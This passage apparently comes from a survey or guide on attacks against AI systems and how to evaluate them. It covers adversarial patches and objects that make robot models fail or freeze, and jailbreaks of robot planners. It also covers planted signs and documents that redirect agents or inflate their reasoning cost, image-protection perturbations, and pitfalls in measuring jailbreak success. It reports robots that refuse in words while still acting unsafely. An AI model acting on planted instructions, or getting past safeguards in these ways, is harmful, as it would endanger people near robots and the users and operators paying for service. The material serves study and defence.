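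### A ball with a computed surface

A flat patch looks different from every angle, but a three-dimensional object can be designed to account for this. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) computed a pattern for a sphere with a 3 cm radius and placed the sphere in the robot's workspace. They targeted Pi0 (another spelling of π₀) and RDT, which generates movements by diffusion.

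The search needed no gradients. At each step, the program made two slightly different versions of the pattern, ran the robot in a simulator with each, and compared the results to decide how to change the pattern. It also rotated, scaled and recoloured the pattern so that it would still work from new viewpoints and under new lighting. The search took about a week on one graphics card.

The abstract reports that the ball cut average success rates by "31.2%-39.9%". The results for the 13 simulated tasks show that these are percentage points. The last column below gives the share of the original successes that the robot lost.

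| Model and scene | Success without the ball | With the ball | Drop in points | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDT, clean table | 59.5% | 27.2% | 32.3 | 54% |
| RDT, clutter and random lighting | 33.2% | 2.0% | 31.2 | 94% |
| Pi0, clean table | 76.7% | 36.8% | 39.9 | 52% |
| Pi0, clutter and random lighting | 35.7% | 1.8% | 33.8 | 95% |

The success rates here are averages of the paper's results for each task. The paper's printed averages differ from these by up to 2.4 points, but the drops agree. The smallest drop, 31.2 points, comes from a setting where the robot's success rate fell almost to zero.

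For the physical trials, the team 3D-printed the ball and tried five tasks on a two-armed Aloha robot. RDT's average success rate fell 25.6 points, from 43.2% to 17.6%, and Pi0's fell 31.8 points, from 60.2% to 28.4%. These drops were about 81–82% as large as those in simulation. One passage in the paper mistakenly describes the 81–82% as the fall in success itself.

Yang and colleagues ran no trials with a plain ball, so we don't know how much of the drop in success came from the pattern. When they computed the pattern using only the part of the objective that makes movements jerky, a ball of the same size cut simulated success by only 7.7–11.6 points. Unless that pattern somehow helped the robot, a plain ball should do no more harm than this, and the full pattern accounts for most of the effect. This is an inference from simulation, and a tester with a real robot can check it by putting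 a plain ball on the table.

The ball was also less effective when fewer cameras could see it. In simulation, a ball visible to only one camera cut success by 14.3–18.6 points.

### Making the robot stop

A stopped robot looks much like one that has finished its job, so operators may be slow to notice. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FreezeVLA*, look for a change to the camera image that makes the model output its stop signal whatever the user asks. With p as the instruction, the objective is

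minimise over δ, maximise over p: −log Pr(stop | x + δ, p) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 4/255

The program first swaps words in 20 sample instructions for synonyms that make stopping less likely, then adjusts the image to make the model stop despite the new wording, and repeats both steps. With this method, 95.4% of the altered images stopped OpenVLA, 73.3% stopped SpatialVLA and 59.8% stopped π₀.

Most of the gain came from computing the image for many instructions. On OpenVLA, an image computed for one instruction worked 17.0% of the time under others, compared with 92.0% for an image computed for 20 randomly chosen instructions. The synonym search and better sample instructions added only 3.4 points.

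Freezing a robot has an advantage over other attacks because a still robot keeps seeing nearly the same picture, whereas movement changes the camera view and may spoil the perturbation. But the study counted images rather than whole tasks and used no physical robots, so it didn't measure how long a real robot would stay frozen when people walk past or the light changes. The attacker also needs the model's weights and control over the camera feed.

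Attackers can also stop some robots without altering any images. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, a survey by Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), lists an attack that abuses the phrases meant to trigger a safety stop in robots controlled by language models.

### What a flow-matching decoder changes

UADA and related attacks rely on OpenVLA's movement tokens, so they don't run on π₀. *DRIFT* (2026), a patch attack on flow-matching models, gives π₀'s step-by-step denoising as a likely reason that attacks on token models don't transfer directly.

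Ye and colleagues replace the target tokens with target directions of travel. The decoder computes a direction v at each point z and time s on the way from noise to movement, so the attacker minimises the average of

‖v(z, s | altered image, user's instruction) − v(z, s | normal image, attacker's instruction)‖²

over matching points and times. Patches aimed at the image encoder, such as EDPA, need no such change.

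The freezing result for π₀ is weak evidence about flow-matching decoders. The model stopped by producing an end-of-sequence token, which these decoders don't have, so the test may have used π₀'s token-based variant. To freeze the flow-matching version, an attacker would have to aim for movements close to zero.

### Why most VLA models can't be jailbroken in the usual sense

A jailbreak makes a learned refusal less likely. Most VLA models never learned one. As Li and colleagues set out in their survey of robot safety, developers usually train them to minimise

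−Σₜ log π(aₜ | images so far, instruction)

where aₜ is the demonstrator's movement at step t. This rewards copying the demonstrator and contains nothing about declining. If such a model carries out a harmful command, the user hasn't got past any restriction, and the finding to report is that the robot has no safeguard at that point. If it doesn't carry out the command, it may only lack the skill.

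Before trying any attack, a tester should give the robot the harmful command in plain words and pair it with a harmless task that needs the same movements. If the robot can push a block to the edge of a table but won't push a full glass there, it is doing something like refusing, whereas failure at both tasks gives no evidence about safety.

Jailbreaks apply to robots in which a safety-trained language model plans the work and other software carries it out. RoboPAIR adapts the PAIR search to these robots and adds a check that the robot can execute the resulting commands. Li and colleagues report that it succeeded every time on a self-driving model, a wheeled robot planned by GPT-4o and a robot dog that used GPT-3.5. Those planners are old, so the rate is weak evidence about current ones. Many planners refuse very little even without a jailbreak. On SafeAgentBench, which has 750 simulated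 tasks, the most cautious of eight agents rejected only 10% of the openly hazardous ones.

A tester has to record what the robot does, because the planner's reply can make an attack look more or less successful than it was. Liu and colleagues note that a physical attack needs the model to accept the request, produce a workable plan and have a body that can carry it out. Many attacks that succeed in text fail because the arm can't reach or the robot lacks the skill. BadRobot, another jailbreak study, found that a model can also refuse in words while still issuing the unsafe action.

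### Instructions left in the robot's surroundings

A stranger can also write an instruction on a sign, a label or a sheet of paper. This is the physical form of the indirect prompt injection that affects software agents. Liu and colleagues distinguish it from adversarial patches, which make the model misread the scene. A model that follows a written instruction has read the scene correctly but treats a stranger's words as an order. A more robust image encoder therefore won't prevent this, and might even read the sign more accurately.

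A filter for dangerous text won't solve the problem either, since "take the box to the other door" is harmless in itself. The robot needs a rule about whose words may change its task. It can reasonably learn from a sign that a floor is wet, but it shouldn't accept a new destination from one.

Liu and colleagues list several such attacks, including one that used printed text to hijack a real robot, but the targets in their table are robots whose actions are planned by a language model or VLM. The only VLA model they list as attacked through the meaning of its surroundings had a backdoor. Few tests have checked whether an ordinary VLA model, trained to copy movements, would follow a written sign. A tester can show the robot a printed instruction, then a sign of the same size with unrelated text, and compare what the robot does.

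### Retraining the encoder or the policy

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA's encoder to give the same vectors with a patch in view as without one. They minimised

½‖E(v) − E₀(v)‖² + ½‖E(v with patch) − E₀(v)‖²

where E₀ is the original encoder, E is the new one and v is a normal image. The first half keeps normal performance from slipping.

| Attack | Failures before | Failures after |
|---|---|---|
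| None | 25.3% | 26.8% |
| EDPA | 100% | 65.8% |
| UADA | 97.4% | 78.3% |
| UPA, which pushes the arm's position off course | 97.4% | 61.4% |

The defence needs few resources and adds no delay while the robot works. But the robot still fails most of its tasks under attack, and an attacker who recomputes the patch for the new encoder might make it fail even more often.

Constrained training changes what the policy learns. SafeVLA, which Li and colleagues describe, maximises the reward for finishing tasks on condition that

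E[Σₜ γᵗ · cₜ] ≤ d

Here cₜ is a penalty for unsafe behaviour at step t, γ gives later steps less weight and d is the limit. This constraint trains the policy to avoid some harmful movements, which ordinary imitation does not. But the limit applies to an average over the situations in training, so it gives no guarantee in the situations outside training that an attacker would pick.

### Checking the robot while it moves

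Most patches confuse the model about where the robot itself is, and joint sensors give an independent answer. Wang, Xu and Li use this as an alarm. Their program takes the joint positions, the arm's known shape and the camera's calibration, and works out which regions of the image the arm should fill. It then scores how much each region looks like a robot to the model's own encoder, turns the scores into weights πₖ that add up to 1, and computes

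D = √(Σₖ πₖ · dₖ²)

where dₖ is the distance from region k to the nearest region where the arm should be. Suppose a normal image puts 2% of the weight on something 10 regions away from the arm, and the rest on the arm. D is then 1.4. If a patch at the same distance attracts 20% of the weight, D rises to 4.5. When D passes a threshold, the program finds the regions responsible and makes the encoder ignore them.

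Wang and colleagues report that this defence detected a range of patches and improved task success under attack, both in simulation and on a real arm. Two attacks they designed to evade the check did less damage than the original attacks. This is better evidence than most robot defences have. But the check detects only confusion about the robot, so a sign with a written instruction could leave D unchanged. Finding the patch also takes several gradient calculations, so it is probably slower than detecting an attack.

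A monitor's speed determines what it can prevent. The table combines rates from Li and colleagues with a simple calculation for an arm moving at half a metre per second.

| Check | Speed | Distance the arm moves first |
|---|---|---|
| A language model or VLM that reviews the task | About once a second | 50 cm |
| RC-NF, which detects unusual movement | Under 100 milliseconds | Up to 5 cm |
| ATACOM, which moves unsafe commands to the nearest safe one | About 60 times a second | 8 mm |

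A model that can recognize that the robot is putting a metal bowl in a microwave is too slow to stop a collision. Developers therefore combine it with a faster check, which can stop the collision but can't identify what the bowl is for. The fast check enforces rules that the slow model sets.

### Hard limits on movement

In the fast checks, the controller usually replaces the model's commanded movement u with the closest allowed movement a, the one that minimises ‖a − u‖². If the model commands the hand to move 5 cm towards a person and the boundary is 3 cm away, the hand moves 3 cm.

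Such a limit is reliable only if the information it uses is accurate. A cap on speed or force relies on the robot's own sensors, which a printed pattern can't affect. But a rule to keep 20 cm from a laptop depends on the laptop's position, and if a camera supplies that position, an attacker may be able to move the boundary. Limits also block some legitimate work. Li and colleagues warn that repeated corrections can push a robot into positions unlike its training data, where it performs worse.

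Limits on movement don't protect against freezing, because a robot standing still stays within them. The operator needs a separate alarm for lack of progress. One method in Li and colleagues' survey returns the robot to an earlier safe position when it detects a stall. This might also end a freezing attack, since moving the arm can change the camera view, but testers would have to check this with the altered image still in the feed.

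## Making a model slow, costly or useless

An attacker can keep people from using a model without getting past its refusals or stealing anything. The attacker can make each answer take so much computation that the service becomes slow or expensive, or spoil the output so that nobody can use it. Both are availability breakdowns, but people who spoil a model's output are often trying to protect their own pictures.

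*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes latency attacks, in which a single request of normal size causes far more work than usual. Unlike an ordinary denial-of-service attack, a latency attack doesn't flood the server with requests, so a filter that counts requests won't catch it. An assessor who relies on the NIST index (Vassilev and colleagues) could overlook these attacks, because it lists "energy-latency" attacks only under predictive AI.

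### What longer reasoning costs

For a language model that charges by the token, the cost of a request is

cost = input tokens × input price + (reasoning tokens + answer tokens) × output price

Reasoning tokens are the working that a model writes before its answer. Providers often hide them but still charge for them.

Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *OverThink*, increase the reasoning by planting a puzzle in a web page or document that the model reads for its user. This is an indirect prompt injection, but the user still gets a normal answer and has little reason to complain. The attacker looks for a text z that solves

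maximise E[reasoning tokens(q, z)] subject to answer(q, z) ≈ normal answer

where q is the user's question. The formula uses an average because the same input can produce different amounts of reasoning. Harder puzzles don't always work better. Sudoku drew an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens from three models, while problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad drew 8,923. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a puzzle with many small, checkable steps keeps the model checking and backtracking.

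The table combines token counts measured on OpenAI's o1 with quoted GPT-5.5 Pro prices of $60 per million input tokens and $270 per million output tokens.

| Material the model reads | Input tokens | Reasoning and answer tokens | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long web page | 7,270 | 640 | $0.61 |
| The same, with a puzzle | 7,600 | 7,220 | $2.41 |
| Short passage | 160 | 190 | $0.06 |
| The same, with a puzzle | 490 | 7,480 | $2.05 |

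For the long page, reasoning rose 13-fold but the bill rose only 4-fold. For the short passage, reasoning rose 46-fold and the bill 34-fold. A tester should therefore report the whole bill. If users pay a flat fee, the company that runs the application bears the extra cost.

### Agents, pictures and video

Coding agents can encounter a puzzle in a project's files or in a skill file, which contains instructions for a certain kind of task. With a poisoned skill file, reasoning tokens rose 4.3-fold in Codex, 2.8-fold in Claude Code and 12.7-fold in OpenCode. (The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 17-fold.) Every agent still passed all its unit tests, so testing the finished code would not have revealed the attack.

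Kumar and colleagues consider Claude Code the most robust, because puzzles in README files and source code increased its reasoning tokens by only 10–40%. But its other output more than doubled in both cases, from about 2,500 tokens to 5,300 and 6,500. A tester who counted only reasoning tokens would have missed most of the extra tokens.

An attacker can also use a picture to make a vision-language model write at length. According to *ChronoPatch* (2026), which presents an attack of this kind, computation rises roughly in proportion to the number of tokens generated. With access to gradients, the attacker can make the token that ends the answer less likely at every position:

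minimise Σᵢ p(end | v + δ, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here v is the picture, δ is the perturbation and y₁ … yᵢ₋₁ is the answer so far.

Methods built for still images work poorly on video. *VidDoS* (2026) explains that video models combine information across frames, which tends to filter out a perturbation of a single frame. It instead trains one patch that works on many videos. The table gives its results and several others, mostly as compiled by Gu and colleagues.

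| Attack | Reported increase |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant details added to a picture (OverThink) | Reasoning tokens: 1.5× on Sonnet 5, 2.2× on GPT-5, 2.7× on Kimi K2.6 |
| Altered pixels, found without the weights (VLMInferSlow) | Up to 2.3× the length and 2.2× the delay |
| Patch in a video (VidDoS) | More than 205× the tokens and 15× the delay |
| Prompts that cause long reasoning (ReasoningBomb) | 6–7× the tokens |
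| Edited descriptions of an agent's tools (Beyond Max Tokens) | Up to 658× the cost |
| Text aimed at a safety checker that reasons | 13–63× the tokens and up to 148× the delay |

We can't use these figures to rank the attacks, because each study used its own models and its own definition of normal. The largest possible increase also depends on the service's output limit. If a normal answer has 100 tokens, an attack can lengthen it at most 40-fold under a 4,000-token limit and tenfold under a 1,000-token limit. ReasoningBomb also reports a ratio of 286.7, but that compares the output with the attacker's short prompt, not with a normal answer.

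An attack on a shared component can affect other users. In the safety-checker study, one poisoned document could leave other agents waiting for the same checker. Testers should therefore measure delays for both the attacked request and ordinary users while the attack runs.

A robot controlled by a vision-language model may slow down when it reads text in its surroundings. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) found that text that seems to call for more reasoning has this effect, while arbitrary text doesn't reliably do so. A test therefore needs to compare the attack text with a control, an ordinary sign of the same size. Unlike an attack that freezes a robot, this one depends on extra computation.

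### Why a fixed number of steps helps

A diffusion generator's running time is roughly proportional to its number of steps. *FARE* (2026), a study of how to detect providers that secretly substitute a cheaper image generator, measured 1.311 seconds per image at 20 steps, 0.701 at 10 and 0.384 at 5. These times fit a fixed 0.075 seconds plus about 0.062 seconds per step.

A prompt changes what those steps draw but not how many run, so an attack that works by delaying the end of an answer should have little effect on such a generator, and even less on a one-step consistency model. This is an inference from the design, since the attacks above all targeted models whose output varies in length.

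There are three likely exceptions. First, users can often set the number of steps, the resolution and the number of frames, as *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) notes. In its measurements, generating one video took between 26 and 1,160 kilojoules. An attacker could choose the settings that use the most energy, but the operator can cap them. Second, some generators may adjust the number of steps to the request, as *Efficient Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) proposes, and an attacker could then try to write requests that take more steps. Third, a language model that checks the prompt before generation can itself be slow.

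### Perturbations that protect a picture

People who post a photograph can't control who edits it later, but they can first add a perturbation meant to make a model's edits fail. Researchers call this immunization. The owner is technically the attacker but wants to protect the photograph. Someone else could use the same method to sabotage the stock photographs that a design company edits.

PhotoGuard, which Hadi Salman and colleagues published in 2023, comes in two versions. One targets the encoder E, which compresses the picture x before editing:

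maximise ‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖ subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The editor then starts from a wrong description of the picture. The other version targets the complete editor f:

minimise ‖f(x + δ) − y‖² subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where y is a useless result, such as a black square. According to *Towards Transferable Defense Against Malicious Image Edits* (2025), the encoder version is simple but gives limited protection, while the full version is stronger but takes much more computation.

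A third approach targets the denoiser. The program adds noise n to the protected picture and looks for a δ that makes the denoiser predict that noise badly:

maximise E‖n − predicted noise(xₜ, t, c)‖² subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here xₜ is the noisy picture at step t and c is the prompt or other condition. The protector changes the picture to maximise the same error that training minimises by changing the weights. *Anti-I2V* (2026) starts from this objective to try to stop people from turning someone's photograph into a video. *SPIN* (2026) avoids running every step by estimating the finished edit from one partly denoised state.

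Someone can fine-tune a generator on an artist's work to imitate the artist's style. Glaze changes the artwork so that the generator learns a different style. Nightshade is meant to make a generator produce bad images of a whole subject for every user.

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Mismatch and Perceptual Degradation*, count protection against image editing as successful only if the edited picture doesn't match the instruction or looks badly degraded. Changing the result isn't enough, because if someone asks for a person to appear in a prison cell, a different but convincing cell still does the harm.

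### Does the protection last?

Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, tested six kinds of protection on 2,100 editing tasks. They computed every perturbation for Stable Diffusion 1.5, then tried to remove it before editing, a step called purification. Their purifier, EditorClean, uses an adapted version of another image model, FLUX.1, to redraw the picture without noise. Training it took about four hours on 2,000 public images, and cleaning a picture takes about a minute.

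The table shows how closely each edit matched the edit of the unprotected picture, measured by PSNR in decibels. Higher numbers mean less of the protection survived.

| Protection | No purification | No purification, Stable Diffusion 2.0 | JPEG compression | EditorClean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 15.7 | 15.1 | 16.3 | 18.5 |
| AdvPaint | 13.8 | 13.9 | 16.9 | 19.4 |
| DiffusionGuard | 15.2 | 15.3 | 18.4 | 19.3 |
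| Mist | 14.6 | 14.2 | 16.3 | 17.9 |
| PhotoGuard | 14.7 | 14.2 | 15.8 on 2.0; 16.4 on 1.5 | 17.5 |
| SDS | 16.0 | 15.7 | 17.0 | 19.1 |

Without purification, the protection carried over well to Stable Diffusion 2.0, a newer version of the same model. Purification clearly weakened it, but the paper's title overstates the result. Merely compressing an unprotected picture gave 22.2, so the purified pictures still didn't behave quite like clean ones. A failed edit can also get the same PSNR as a different but successful one, which is the problem Dong and colleagues raise.

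Protection fails much more clearly on current commercial editors. In *MIRAGE*, Nasery, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested PhotoGuard and other existing protection methods on OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image and xAI's Grok Imagine. The methods disrupted a local FLUX model but had very little effect on the three commercial services.

MIRAGE instead makes an innocent photograph resemble forbidden content to the service's safety filter, so the service refuses to edit it whatever the instruction. This worked more than 88% of the time on all three services. Shrinking the picture to half its size or compressing it heavily made no difference, but a crop typical of social media reduced the rate to 72% on GPT-Image-2. An editor can weaken the protection by running the calculation in reverse with public models. When Nasery and colleagues did this, refusals fell to 12.5% on Gemini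 and Grok, though the picture was also degraded. Editing on a local model avoids the filter altogether. Results on Grok also changed within a month, and any service that makes its filter more accurate may unintentionally remove the protection.

### The artists' case and the critics' findings

*Glaze* (2023) reports that adding noise to protected artwork or compressing it doesn't defeat the protection. A training method meant to resist the protection's perturbations also failed. Adding noise doesn't help the attacker because a generator trained on noisy pictures learns to produce noisy pictures, and artists judged the protection successful when the imitation looked poor. This is a sensible test, since a poor imitation is less likely to take work away from the artist.

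The critics tried better ways of removing protections from pictures. Zhao and colleagues cite Hönig and colleagues, who found that simple processing such as adding noise or upscaling could weaken Glaze and Mist. They also cite LightShed, which learns a protection's typical pattern and subtracts it. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (2026) found that ordinary image models with simple text instructions removed many kinds of protection better than specialised tools did.

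These findings are partly compatible. Adding noise alone may leave an imitator with noisy training pictures, but a good image model can remove both the noise and the protection. The critics' case against lasting protection is stronger, because an artist must choose a perturbation before publishing, while an imitator can keep the file until a better purifier appears. Protection can still deter people who won't bother to clean each picture.

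Few-step editors remain largely untested. *DIA* (2025) found that protection generally weakened as the number of steps rose from 20 to 50 to 1,000, because the later steps could repair more of the damage. A one-step editor might therefore be easier to disrupt. A perturbation aimed at the teacher model's encoder could also work on a few-step editor that keeps that encoder, but one aimed at the teacher's denoiser might not. Testers should check the few-step editor directly rather than rely on these arguments.

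### Resource limits and honest users

**Token limits** work even when an attack goes undetected, which matters because ReasoningBomb got past the detectors in its tests at least 98% of the time. The program that runs the model has to enforce the limit, since the model may not follow an instruction to be brief. The limit should also cover the whole task, because an agent limited to 5,000 tokens per call can still use 100,000 tokens in 20 calls. However, a limit can cut off long answers that honest questions need, and a user may pay for reasoning that stops before the answer begins.

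One possible compromise is to base the reasoning limit on the user's question alone, so that planted text can't raise it. But a simple question about a difficult contract may need more reasoning. Cleaning the text can lower accuracy. When Kumar and colleagues paraphrased the retrieved material, reasoning fell to at most 1.5 times its normal level, but accuracy dropped from 60% to 40–50%.

**Time limits** also catch delays from causes other than extra tokens, such as a slow tool. They may cut off honest users when the service is busy, even if their requests are small.

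**Rate limits** should count tokens or computing time as well as requests. Even then, a limit on each account can hurt honest users, who will use up their own allowances if they ask about a popular web page that contains the puzzle. Gu and colleagues describe a test on an image classifier that passed uncertain cases to a shared cloud model. A cap on the total work from unidentified senders cut the delay for the slowest 1% of honest requests from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. But the system also rejected 52.1% of honest requests from unidentified senders, up from 2.8%.

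**Cost alarms** can reveal an attack that leaves answers unchanged, but they don't limit spending until someone responds. The threshold is hard to set. If 1% of 100,000 daily requests legitimately use more than 5,000 tokens, an alarm at that level will go off 1,000 times a day without any attack. Comparing each request with others of the same kind should reduce false alarms. If the alarm shuts the service down automatically, an attacker can cause an outage by triggering it, so restricting the document, tool or account behind the extra cost is safer.

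## Judging whether a reported result means anything

Success rates for plain forbidden prompts on Sora 2 ranged from about 30% to 90% between studies, so a percentage means little until the reader knows what the team counted. Before the first attempt, an assessor should fix the goal, the access and the success test in a threat statement, and decide who or what will apply the test. The assessor should also fix two more things:

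- **Budget:** the number of tries per target, plus any helper models, computing time and expert hours.
- **Unit counted:** an attempt, a request, a video or a whole task.

A reader should check that an assessment gives each success rate with a range. If 25 of 50 requests succeed, the 95% range is about 37% to 63%. If none of n independent tries succeeds, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so 300 failed tries can't rule out a 1% success rate. Repeated tries on one request aren't independent evidence about other requests, so the range for a whole set of requests should depend on the number of requests.

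### Success per attempt and per target

Suppose a tester makes K attempts on each of n targets, and a grader J returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Attack success rate (ASR) can then mean either of these:

per-attempt ASR = (1 / nK) · Σᵢ Σₜ J(i, t)

per-target ASR = (1 / n) · Σᵢ maxₜ J(i, t)

Suppose the tester makes 100 attempts on each of 10 requests, and 50 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The per-attempt rate is 5%. The per-target rate, which is the share of requests with at least one success, is 10% if all 50 successes come from one request and 100% if every request has at least one.

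More attempts raise the per-target rate even when the attack gets no better. Ahmed and colleagues needed 258 altered requests before Claude 3.7 Sonnet began to recite a Harry Potter book. If each attempt had a 1% chance, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 258 would be

1 − 0.99²⁵⁸ ≈ 92.5%

The result depends heavily on those assumptions. If half the requests succeed 2% of the time and the other half never do, the average is still 1%, but only about 50% of the requests would succeed within 258 attempts. A tester also can't precisely estimate the chance of success per try from one success, because a first success on the 258th try is compatible with any chance from about 0.01% to 1.4%.

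Published comparisons often mix the two rates. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a study that reported 89% success on Llama 2 13B for its own method and 31% for the gradient attack GCG. The new method got 392 replies per request and GCG got one. An attack with a 1% chance of success per reply would succeed at least once in 392 replies 98% of the time.

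Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, at a setting that makes the model's word choice very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply was graded a success. In another team's study, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on this model with about as many tries. The two teams used different graders, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but repetition alone may explain much of that jailbreak's success. Testers who try an attack K times should also try the unaltered request K times.

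Changing the budget can reverse a ranking. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attack that rewrites requests beat one that uses a fictional story by 64% to 32% on the model Vicuna. The rewriting attack had up to 25 replies per request, while the story attack had one. When each had at most five, the story attack won by 66% to 16%. The rewriting attack also went from five starting points to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

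### What automated graders get wrong

The simplest grader counts a reply as a success if it contains no refusal phrase. Nguyen and colleagues compared this keyword test with a grader that follows a rubric. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic succeeded 96.0% of the time according to the keyword test and 2.7% according to the rubric grader. The team read 50 of the replies from Vicuna and found that in 31 of them the model had only translated the request back into English.

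The rubric comes from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), which found that jailbreaks tend to make a model less capable, so a reply can comply and still be useless. The score is

z = (1 − r) · (s + c − 2) / 8

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and s and c rate how specific and convincing the reply is, from 1 to 5. Nguyen and colleagues counted scores above 0.5 as successes. Such scores have their own critics: according to *JailMeter* (2026), clutter that a jailbreak adds to the reply can distort them.

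*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six graders on two sets of replies that people had labelled. The best, JADES, splits the request into smaller questions and scores each answer. It agreed with people on 92.3% of one set and 95.2% of the other. The JailbreakBench grader agreed on 85.5% of the second set, but about a third of the successes it reported were false, and it missed about a quarter of the real ones. From Mu's figures, it would have reported a success rate of about 26% when the true rate was 22%, so an overall rate can be close to correct even when many individual verdicts are wrong.

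*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four graders with 6,642 human labels and found that they did little better than guessing. For replies from Llama 3.1 8B, one grader's AUC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack. Averaging several graders didn't solve the problem.

The two studies are compatible, because people in the second labelled only replies that another automated grader had already flagged as harmful, which excluded most of the easy cases, such as plain refusals. The second study shows that one automated grader is a poor check on another's positives, but it doesn't show that graders are useless on ordinary replies.

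Wrongly flagged replies inflate success rates most for attacks that make many tries, because a single flagged reply counts as a success. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, and the errors are independent, it will almost certainly flag at least one of 10,000 harmless replies. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after each rate was multiplied by the share of flagged replies that people confirmed.

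Graders can also make two equally safe systems look different. If α is the true success rate, then on average

measured rate = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes the grader catches and FPR is the share of failures it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that each fail half the time, and a grader that is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the grader misses more successes on one system and raises more false alarms on the other. A tester should therefore have people label a sample for each system and each attack, including replies the grader passed.

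The number of judge votes required to count an attack as successful can also change how models rank. Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* uses five judge models. If one vote is enough, Opus 4.8 looks weaker than Fable 5.1, with a success rate of 10.39% against 9.91%. Under the paper's four-vote requirement, Fable 5.1 looks weaker, with 8.19% against 5.76%. In a small sample of confirmed successes against Fable 5.1, about a fifth of the replies opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing and then supplied the forbidden content. A keyword test would miss some of these, so its errors can lower the measured success rate as well as raise it.

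### Calling a video unsafe because of one frame

Chen and colleagues, in their two-frame video study, took one frame every half second from five-second videos and counted the whole video as unsafe if any frame was. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 2% of harmless frames, and its errors are independent. With ten frames, the chance of flagging a harmless video is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

Neighbouring frames look alike, so the errors probably come in clusters, and the real false-alarm rate is likely between 2% and 18%. Longer videos make the problem worse, because a ten-second video sampled at the same rate has 20 frames and a false-alarm rate of up to 33%.

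A tester could require two flagged frames, which cuts the false-positive rate for ten frames to 1.6% but misses a violation that appears in only one sampled frame. The better check is to run the same rule on harmless videos from the same generator. If the rule flags 18% of those and catches 90% of the unsafe ones, a measured success rate of 40% corresponds to a true rate of about 31%.

### Requests that needed no attack

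Some requests used to test jailbreaks don't break the rules they were meant to break. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the 160 requests in the study of 17 jailbreaks, which were meant to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. One was about how adult content creators manage their online presence. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova's team judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two harmless. The models in the jailbreak study answered 31% to 52% of the 160 requests without any jailbreak.

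Such requests make a model look unsafe even without an attack, so the tester should have someone check each one against the actual policy.

### Defences that face only old attacks

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks that all repeatedly propose inputs, score the results and use the best to propose more. Depending on the defence, the proposals came from gradients, reinforcement learning, a genetic search or people. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks exceeded 90% against most of the defences. The team checked the successes by hand, so grader errors are an unlikely explanation.

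Two of these defences, marking untrusted text and repeating the user's request after it, let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks. The adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. AutoDojo's attacks succeeded only 5.4% of the time against marked text on GPT-5.4-mini, but the attackers and models differed, so neither rate measures the defence alone. Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers generous computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take.

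*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found the same pattern on a smaller scale. The defences that did best against fixed injections let through up to 50.0% of adaptive ones.

Web agents show why a test should also record how far an attack gets. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, put ordinary-looking pop-ups on copies of ten websites. They used page addresses, the agent's actions and server logs to record three stages:

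- Diversion: the agent reaches the attacker's page.
- Engagement: it interacts with that page.
- Compromise: it downloads a file, grants a permission or types into a sign-in form.

The attacker could revise each pop-up for up to ten rounds, using feedback from the defence. Compromise rates averaged about 92%, both for agents that see only screenshots and for agents that also read the page's elements.

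Using logs avoids the problem of an unreliable grader, but the result still depends on the rule for what counts as a compromise. Here, any text typed into the sign-in form counted, so those cases don't show that an agent gave away a password. The websites were also screenshots with a pop-up on top, so an agent that ignored the pop-up had little else to click. Testing a harmless pop-up in the same place would show how much of the 92% comes from that set-up.

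### Which way each fault pushes the result

| Fault | Usual effect | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| The grader counts useless answers as harmful | Attack looks too strong | Human labels for each attack and system |
| The model would have answered the plain request | Attack looks too strong | Plain requests with the same number of tries |
| The defence faced only old attacks | Defence looks too strong | An attack designed against that defence |
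| The test ignores output quality | Attack looks too strong if its output is useless; defence looks too cheap if it spoils normal output | Usefulness of attacked output, and results on harmless tasks |
| The target is out of date | Attack usually looks too strong | A rerun on the current version |
| The team tested only in simulation | Attack usually looks too strong | Physical trials with a plain object as a control |

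The last two effects aren't certain. Fable 5.1 was easier to persuade than the older Fable 5, so a result on an old model can also understate the danger. The patterned ball kept about four-fifths of its effect in physical trials, but other attacks may lose more under real lighting and camera angles. For the same reason, a defence that works only in simulation can look stronger than it is.

### Comparing different kinds of model

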